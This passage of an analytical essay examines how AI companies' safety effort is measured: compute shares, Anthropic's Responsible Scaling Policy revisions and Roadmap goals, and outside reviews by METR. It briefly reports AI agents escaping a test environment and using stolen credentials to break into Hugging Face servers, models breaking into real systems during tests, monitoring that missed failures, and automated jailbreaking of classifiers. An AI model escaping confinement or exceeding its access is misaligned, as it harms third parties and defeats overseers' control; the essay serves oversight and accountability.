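This is sensible for enforcing a limit, but a safety researcher whose experiment might also improve the product would have to compete with the company's main training runs for a restricted supply of chips. She might choose a project with no commercial value instead. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to move in roughly this direction, towards problems that bigger models won't solve anyway. But an idea's effect on capabilities doesn't determine how important it is for safety, and some of the best safety ideas may help both.

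The economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives another reason to care about the overlap. In the model, a company divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Capabilities research brings dangerous models closer, and safety research builds up knowledge that makes them less dangerous. A regulator wants to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but can't take too much away from customers or delay any capability for too long.

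Gan compares taking extra compute for safety from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also keeps the company at each level of danger for longer and makes customers wait for better models. Which source is better depends mainly on how much customers will gain once the period of rapid development is over. If they will gain a lot, delaying those gains is a large loss, so the compute should come from customers.

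In the model's main case, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. But Gan assumes that safety research reduces danger, so the model can't be evidence that it does. Real safety research might yield much less knowledge from the same compute.

Among the rules Gan tested, a company loses little by committing to a fixed share for safety before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, unless that research also advances capabilities. Much research advances both safety and capabilities. When it does, a pledge like OpenAI's would be riskier than it looks, because some of the compute reserved for safety would also hasten the danger.

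Anthropic's 6% and Dean and Larsen's example both leave mixed work out of the safety category. A company that wanted to advertise its safety effort could include it. If 16 of the 64 points of capabilities research in the example had some benefit for safety, counting them would raise the safety share from 5.9% to 29%. Publishing separate figures for work that helps only safety, only capabilities, or both would be more informative. Companies would still argue about borderline projects, but readers would see how much of the total was in dispute.

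### Counting people and papers

Headcounts avoid some of these problems, because one enormous training run can't dominate them. Few are public, though, and most of those come from journalists and former employees. The Washington Post, for example, contrasted xAI's two or three safety staff with the dozens at its rivals. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people there who worked on long-term risks from very capable AI had left, leaving about 16.

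The gap between two people and dozens is too wide to be explained by different definitions of safety research, though smaller gaps may well be. When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, some of its members moved to other groups. One person might count them all as lost to safety research, while another might say that OpenAI had spread safety expertise through the company. We would need to know what those people worked on next to decide which is right.

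*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is one of the more careful counts of safety papers. It identifies 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024, that were relevant to preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, an average of fewer than three a month for the three companies combined.

Delaney et al. were more interested in what the papers covered than in the total. They listed the study of models with deliberately planted flaws among the neglected subjects. Marks et al. and Sheshadri et al. have since published such studies, so the count is a poor guide to what companies study now. It also misses unpublished research. Delaney et al. note that a company can have good reasons for secrecy, for example if a paper would show attackers how to get past its safeguards.

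AI agents make both counts harder to interpret. IT之家 reports that Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude itself made these judgements after studying how Anthropic's staff carried out a large sample of tasks. A safety team of ten people with a thousand agents may run more experiments and write more papers than a team of a hundred people without agents.

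As AI agents do more of the research, compute becomes a better measure of effort, because it runs the agents as well as their experiments. A company could once give safety a small share of its compute and still have a large safety staff, who did most of their work with pen and paper. If agents do most of the research, a team with little compute will also have few researchers.

### When would more compute help?

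Even a perfect measure of effort would not show what the effort achieved. Such a measure could still be useful if a shortage of compute is holding safety research back, but the evidence on that is mixed.

Some good safety research has cost very little. Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment cost $18,000, and doubling its compute would not have noticeably changed any company's published safety share. The DeepMind team that compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes learned something important because linear probes, a very simple method, worked better.

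Other safety research is expensive, and only a large company can do it. For example, Højmark and colleagues trained 144 copies of o3 for one experiment, using versions that only OpenAI had. Leike's complaint in 2024 is direct evidence that some safety researchers have run short of computing power.

It is also easy to overestimate how much the best use of extra compute would help. Anthropic's audit of about 4,100 sessions could miss a failure that occurs once in 1,400. With ten times the compute, the company could run 41,000 sessions and lower that threshold to about one in 14,000, at least for situations like those in the audit. The larger audit would still have missed the conduct of Mythos 5 in cybersecurity exercises, because nobody had thought to write a scenario of that kind, though adding one would have taken very little compute.

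A target for safety's share of compute could make this worse. A team that had to use 25% of its company's compute by the end of the year could most easily meet the target by repeating its existing audits on a huge scale. Inventing a new kind of test would use much less compute and might take months.

It would be more useful to know how often a company refuses safety researchers' requests for compute, and how long they wait when it agrees. If a company used 6% of its research compute on safety and had refused no reasonable requests, its researchers would need better ideas more than extra compute. If it used 15% and had a long queue of promising experiments, more compute would probably help. This measure has weaknesses too, since people stop asking when they expect a refusal. But it would have revealed the trouble at OpenAI long before the Superalignment team's leaders resigned.

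## Do thresholds and published safety goals bind a company?

A company that reserves compute for safety research can still release a model whenever it likes. A capability threshold, the level of model ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards, is meant to limit that freedom. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the company must, under its policy, have those safeguards in place before it continues training the model or releases it.

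Thresholds are appealing partly because a company doesn't have to measure safety research as a whole. It only has to find out whether a model has a particular capability and whether a particular safeguard works. A threshold also gives more people a reason to care about safety work. If a product can't launch until its misuse filters are ready, the product manager may well lend the filter team some engineers. Thresholds are much like the rules that Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest employers use where rewards work badly.

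### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It put its best model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if, compared with search engines and textbooks, it substantially increased the risk of misuse causing a catastrophe, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

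Models become more capable during training, so a company that tests only at the end may find that it has already built something dangerous. Anthropic therefore wanted its tests to trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute, which is roughly the compute that training would have needed without any improvements in method. It planned to run the tests each time effective compute grew by a factor of four.

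Suppose the tests trigger a warning at 1 unit, so the danger begins at 6. A model at 0.99 units passes. By the next test, after a fourfold increase, it has reached 3.96, which triggers the warning before the model becomes dangerous. If Anthropic had tested only after each eightfold increase, the model could have reached 7.9 and become dangerous before the next test.

If a test triggered and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic had to lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and executives would decide whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But it said it might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global disaster. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the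 British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

Within a year, Anthropic had trouble with the measurements. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area it had not designed the tests around the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict capabilities that precisely. None of this was very serious, but version 2.0 of the policy, published at the same time, extended one testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. It also replaced the prescribed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold.

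Version 2.0 also made the pause more conditional. In their analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, point to a footnote in the policy that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time in May 2025. They include classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and tighter security against theft of model weights. The company was not sure that its new model had crossed the threshold that requires them, but it activated them as a precaution because it could no longer make a strong case that the model hadn't.

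Anthropic credits the RSP with this work, and says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply. This is the company's own account, and nobody can check what it would have done without the policy. Some other companies have built similar classifiers for biological weapons, so Anthropic might have done so anyway, though they may have been following its example. I think the company's explanation is still plausible, because these filters need help from many departments with other priorities, and a launch requirement is a good way to get that help.

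In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to meet. Version 2.2 of the RSP, which took effect on 14 May 2025, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who decides to steal the model's weights. Anthropic argued that so few employees could do this that it hardly affected the risk, and that for biological weapons the bigger danger was a jailbreak that thousands of people could use. That may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether the company changed the standard for those reasons or because it was hard to meet.

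### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic said this was partly because its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Failing these tests was good evidence that the risk was low, but passing them is much weaker evidence that the risk is high, because producing a pathogen takes much more than answering questions about it.

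Better evidence requires slower experiments. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If a trial took ten months and the company released a model every two months, the tested model would be five releases old when the trial ended.

Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. But ambiguous results weakened the case for action, and American politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to protect model weights from the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

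In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is Goodhart's law applied to a danger signal. Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept a higher one. Anthropic had meanwhile published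 a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did some of the work that the threshold would have required without declaring that the model had crossed it.

### What remains of the commitment

Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. Most of the stronger measures are now recommendations for the whole industry. Whether Anthropic will delay a model for safety depends partly on its rivals. The July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out three situations, and the last row of the table below adds an obvious one that the policy leaves out. "Highly capable" means, roughly, able to automate AI research.

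| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clearly no rival will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection | Yes |
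| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close rival has weaker safeguards | Nothing specific | Anthropic's choice |

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the situation the policy leaves out is the most likely one. However, Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the policy does not cover.

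Mowshowitz mainly objects that a finished model no longer has to pass a test before release. Anthropic has to make a strong argument in some circumstances, but it also judges whether the argument is strong, and a company that badly wants to release a model can usually convince itself. He also worries that Anthropic will no longer prepare for a pause. It has dropped its 2023 promise to plan its finances for one, and a company that has committed all its money and chips may not be able to afford to stop.

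### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3.0 replaces the old promises with a requirement that Anthropic publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated but non-binding safety goals. The company says it will openly grade its own progress, and it hopes public deadlines will help departments coordinate on work that may conflict with commercial priorities.

The Roadmap is also an unusual attempt to measure safety work, because Anthropic names the results it wants in advance. The original list had eight goals. The current Roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026, and Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals* (2026), give the wording of these goals and show what happened to them.

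| Goal | Original date | What would count as success | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Choosing and starting one to three | Met |
| Study how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finishing an internal report | Met |
| Write a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Publishing proposals | Met, by Anthropic's account |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Several checks on training data and behaviour | Retired |
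| Improve internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Finding more substantial jailbreaks than outside participants | Met early |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | "Effective" investigations with little or no human help | Open |
| Monitor internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | "Comprehensive" central records, analysed by AI | Open |
| Strengthen security generally | 1 July 2027 | A "strong majority" of a list of improvements | Open |

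Only the first three goals have an obvious end point, and two of those involve work that outsiders can't see. The red-teaming goal includes a comparison, which is better than a simple deadline, but someone still has to judge which findings are more substantial. "Effective" and "comprehensive" can be read in many ways, and a "strong majority" might be 60% or 90%. Employees see a version without the public redactions, so they may have more to check against.

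Anthropic announced on 2 April that it had met the first two goals. It had been highly confident of meeting both. They required only a decision to start something and a finished document, so Anthropic could meet them without improving safety.

Anthropic then postponed the first phase of one of its two new security projects, which was to work out how the company could operate under extreme security, for example on networks cut off from the internet. The phase was due on 15 May, but on 5 May Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September, explaining that it wanted to spend the resources on more general security improvements. On the same day, it decided not to set a follow-up goal on data retention because it expected other internal processes to provide enough pressure.

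Neither decision broke a promise. The data-retention goal had required Anthropic either to publish a new goal within six weeks or to announce that it wasn't doing so, which it did. A goal worded this way is almost impossible to fail. One of the policy goals Anthropic added in October is similar. By 15 January 2027, the company will publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to.

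### The goals due between July and October

Anthropic recorded the policy goal as complete on 8 July, a week after the target date, saying that its Advanced AI Framework had fulfilled it. It set replacement policy goals in October.

Anthropic reported mixed but fairly good results on the two security projects due on 30 September. For the first, it had built prototypes of isolated working environments and listed the controls it would need, but had given physical security little attention in favour of other work. It considers that it "broadly achieved the substantive components". The second project was a way to verify that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights, so that nobody could secretly swap or alter the model. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on real traffic, and a related system for signing its internal traffic has already caught one harmless fault.

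The red-teaming goal produced the best evidence. Anthropic built an automated system that looks for jailbreaks of its biological weapons classifiers, and compared it with people who had competed for rewards for finding them. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human competitions had lasted weeks or months.

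Anthropic met this goal almost three months early, which was a success because it had been only moderately confident of meeting it. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and the 24 comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same eight questions. More importantly, the result measures how well Anthropic can attack its classifiers rather than how well they resist attack. To show that people are safer, the company would also need to report that the newest classifier was harder to break than the oldest. It plans to publish more details.

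Anthropic did worst on its goal for Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The goal was due on 1 October, and Anthropic retired it on 19 October. The public Constitution was up to date, and the company's alignment assessments now regularly use interpretability, but Anthropic had tested its arguments about alignment on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it intended. It had been highly confident of completing most of the assessment work and only moderately confident about the interpretability, which it did deliver.

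Anthropic had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the Constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That would be a good reason to stop if the checks could find problems. Adding a few deliberate violations to the sample would have tested this, but Anthropic's update doesn't mention such a test.

Anthropic had already reworded the same goal in July. It had originally promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. The new wording allowed 90 days from the deployment of a model trained on the new text, and Anthropic called the change a clarification. If the company revised the document on 1 March and deployed such a model on 1 June, its deadline would move from 30 May to 30 August. The change can reasonably be defended, since a draft that no deployed model has learned from affects hardly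 anyone, but it makes the promise easier to keep.

By 19 October, Anthropic had met four of its eight original goals and retired one, and the other three were not yet due. This count slightly overstates the company's progress, because two of the four goals it met were so easy. It also doesn't show that the Roadmap no longer has a dated goal under the heading of alignment. Anthropic says it is considering which goals would be most effective there, and for now promises only to keep the public Constitution up to date. The remaining goals concern security, monitoring, misuse and policy, where it is easier to define finished work.

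### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also links capabilities to safeguards. The April 2025 version tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI then needs sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards while developing it. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, but the company's leaders make the decision.

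The same version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer.

Public acknowledgement is a useful condition because outsiders can check it. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because once one dangerous model is available to everyone, a second may add little to the danger, and a third even less. Five companies could each honestly use this argument to release a poorly protected model.

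Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. The company recommends a level of security for each. In the February 2025 version, it wrote that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. With its 2026 policy, Anthropic therefore moved closer to a position that Google DeepMind had already taken.

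Thresholds also don't protect against dangers they don't cover. Mowshowitz objects that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer mentions cyber operations, although both rivals treat them as a core test. Williams and Freund note that cyber operations were never a formal category in the old policy either, only a capability that Anthropic was assessing.

### Does a promise bind if the company can rewrite it?

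Anthropic's board can change the RSP after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The policy has had nine versions in under three years. Recent changes have both strengthened and weakened oversight. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports, while in July Anthropic reduced the number of employees who must see those reports unredacted.

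Mowshowitz concludes that the new policy is a plan, not a set of commitments, and that everything depends on trusting Anthropic. Williams and Freund were also negative at first, particularly about losing the promise to pause, but became more positive after studying the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They argue that it had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. Relying on the escape clause would have given the company a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. They prefer that it drop the promise and explain why, because they would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it won't keep.

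This is a good argument against a promise to pause for as long as necessary, but it leaves out smaller promises. Suppose that a delay costs a company $d$ for each week and lasts $w$ weeks, and that abandoning a promise would cost it $R$ in lost trust, resignations and trouble with regulators. A company that cared only about these costs would keep the promise when

$$w\,d < R$$

If $d$ is \$100 million and $R$ is \$1 billion, the promise would hold for a delay of up to ten weeks, but not if the safeguards took three years to build. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning could explain why a promise that Anthropic could rewrite may still have helped to produce the ASL-3 safeguards, which it could afford. It could also explain why the company abandoned the promise before reaching levels that might have required a very long pause. A promise to wait up to two months for a specified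 safeguard might have survived.

Williams and Freund make a related point about $R$. They argue that the old commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. A risk report that admits the danger is unacceptably high but justifies the release anyway would probably cause less of a reaction. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without offering the same transparency.

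The case for transparency has become somewhat stronger since then. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz admits that he was wrong to be sceptical of the company's risk reports, because the August edition contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. Similarly, anyone can see from the Roadmap's log that a deadline moved by four and a half months and that the alignment goal disappeared. But readers learn of these changes only afterwards, and they have to rely on Anthropic's explanation for them.

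Williams and Freund suggest inexpensive ways to make the goals firmer. Anthropic could commit to a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for each Roadmap goal, or require its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. A minimum budget would measure only effort, but the company would find it harder to take people off a safety goal and then report that the goal was less important than it had thought.

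## What do outside assessors find?

Readers mostly have to trust Anthropic when it grades its own safety goals or argues that its models pose little risk. METR, a non-profit evaluator, is one of the few organisations that can check. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and in 2026 it repeatedly agreed with the company's conclusion but found the argument for it weak.

METR's review from May 2026 is typical. Anthropic had argued in February that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents, badly framed questions and answer options that were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still thought the risk was very low, because its own later tests had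 found that the model couldn't do such work in key fields and nobody had publicly reported otherwise. But it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A company that reaches the right answer by a poor method may well use that method again when the answer could be different.

### The October review

Anthropic's next report, published in August, raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Three METR staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined that rating on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and call their work "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on the report's internal version, which contains material left out of the public one.

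The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out an argument in three parts. The first is that Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. The second is that the misalignment Anthropic knows about will do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour without Anthropic's knowledge is very unlikely. The third is that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers, although for severe hidden misalignment of that kind it says only that they are "somewhat likely" to.

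METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to alignment training or safeguards. A simple formula shows why the reason matters:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{tries, if able}) \times P(\text{succeeds, if it tries})$$

A safety argument based on a model's limited capability gets weaker as models improve, and Anthropic is trying to build better models. An argument based on good alignment or strong safeguards could last longer. As an invented example, if there is a 1% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, a 20% chance that it would try, and a 50% chance that nobody would stop it, the risk is 0.1%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5%.

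METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic has four arguments against severe hidden misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, its analysis of how it trained the new models, and its alignment assessment of them. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each argument alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four. That is reasonable if the arguments are fairly independent. But Anthropic's experience with earlier models is probably based partly on the same kind of audit as the assessment of the new ones, and this kind of audit gave the company no warning of Mythos 5's conduct in cybersecurity exercises.

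METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If Anthropic would report a low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it is high, then even an honest and correct report of low risk should reduce the reader's estimate only to about 16%.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since describing what a monitor missed could help someone evade it. But even a careful reader of the public report would have overestimated how well the monitoring worked.

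Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company, but kept all their conclusions.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR found another difference between the public and private versions in November. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

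The public statement was true by that indicator, but it would also have been true if the figure had been 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The private report adds that its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so Anthropic had a reason to say less than two. But the public version left out both the estimate and the doubts about it.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

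METR reached this view with much better access than it had for the October review. It saw extensive internal data as well as the private report, and at the same time published its own estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

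This is a serious reason, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. If a report explained how Anthropic had doubled its speed, its rivals could do the same. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another outside expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion, but no others can examine that evidence.

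### Grading from public documents

Most outside assessors see far less than METR does. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index* using public documents and an optional questionnaire. The December 2025 edition covers eight companies and has 35 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Some indicators concern how models behave, such as their scores on safety benchmarks, and others concern what a company has published, such as its whistleblower policy.

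The institute's staff collected the evidence, and a panel of independent experts graded each company in each domain on the US scale from A to F. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that are more capable than people.

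A company can raise its grade by publishing more. On the usual scale, an A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and a D 1. If the six domains count equally, a company that improves from a D to an A in information sharing adds half a point to its average. That could raise its overall grade from a C to a C+, even if it changed none of its models.

But the index doesn't simply reward the company that publishes the most. Anthropic publishes a great deal about catastrophic risk and still got a D on existential safety. Disclosure also has some value of its own, because it lets other people find mistakes. A company that publishes nothing might be very careful, but outsiders would have little reason to believe it.

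A bigger problem is that public documents can mislead without containing false statements. Someone grading Anthropic from the public August report would have seen a long, detailed argument with an account of how the company monitors its models, but not the examples that lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring. They might have given a higher grade as a result. An index of this kind is better for identifying companies with no published safety plan than for judging whether a published plan works.

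One advantage of the index over inside access is that its graders can compare eight companies on the same indicators without asking any of them for permission. METR has tried to compare companies from the inside. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which had to agree to take part.

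### Who controls the assessment?

The terms of METR's work with Anthropic varied a lot within a few weeks:

| Published in 2026 | What METR used | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October, on misalignment | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact it (it did neither) |
| 5 November, on research speed | The private report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information (it removed most of the key evidence) |
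| 9 November, on Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher | Review and edit the summary (METR approved the final text) |

METR saw the least material for the October review but could publish all of it. In November it saw far more, but readers got less of the evidence. A company is more willing to open its files if it can control what is published, so some of this trade-off may be unavoidable.

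Anthropic had widened METR's access shortly before the first of these appeared, too late for Jurkovic and colleagues to benefit. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. It also gave them company hardware and workspace, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Dario Amodei had promised such access in September and compared it to regulators placing supervisors inside banks.

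Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks this comparison is badly wrong. Bank supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

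The objection about money is weaker, at least for the work on Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) did that evaluation under an unpaid agreement, so it had no fee to lose by criticising the model. It could still lose access, though, and an evaluator of advanced models can't do much without it.

METR's published findings are some evidence that it is independent of Anthropic. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call its report "far from adequate". A sceptic could reply that METR criticised the evidence in May, October and November but agreed each time that the risk was low or very low, which is the conclusion that matters most to Anthropic. METR may have been right each time. We would learn more from a case in which METR thought the risk was unacceptable, because we could see whether it said so and how Anthropic responded.

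Gyges is clearly right that six people can't inspect everything. After its models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them. Six people each reading one flagged transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly 13 years of working days to finish, so Anthropic used Claude to review them instead. An outside team would have to do something similar, and would then rely partly on an AI system to report misconduct by AI systems, possibly including its own earlier versions.

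### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors also need employees who will answer their questions. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, which investigated and published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

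Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the three give different accounts of why they lost their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

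OpenAI disputes this. In a statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct. It has not published the details, and its public explanation does not mention METR.

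Only Korbak says OpenAI gave contact with METR as a reason. His account and the company's could both be largely true, since he may have told METR something he thought it needed for its investigation but his managers thought he had no right to share. Whether the dismissal was fair would then depend on what he shared and what OpenAI had told him about the limits, neither of which is public. The three also deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site.

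The researchers wrote in a joint letter that they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. Either change would be measurable, and OpenAI could address this fear by publishing the terms on which METR works there. Caution among employees would be harder to detect. An employee who isn't sure what she may tell an auditor can give short answers or copy in a lawyer, and the auditor may never know what she left out. A written rule about what staff may share would help both the employee and the company.

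### What changed after outsiders reported a problem?

METR's reviews have changed some documents. Anthropic revised its first report on sabotage risk while METR was reviewing it, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a similar report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the second. METR's review also led Anthropic to plan changes to the February risk report, but these improved the wording without supplying the missing evidence. Even after taking account of the planned changes, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

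Preparing for a review can help even before the reviewers find anything. Anthropic found the first three of its cybersecurity incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. Staff noticed only in August, while assembling material to send to METR, that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, dating from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This discovery led the company to search the 481 million.

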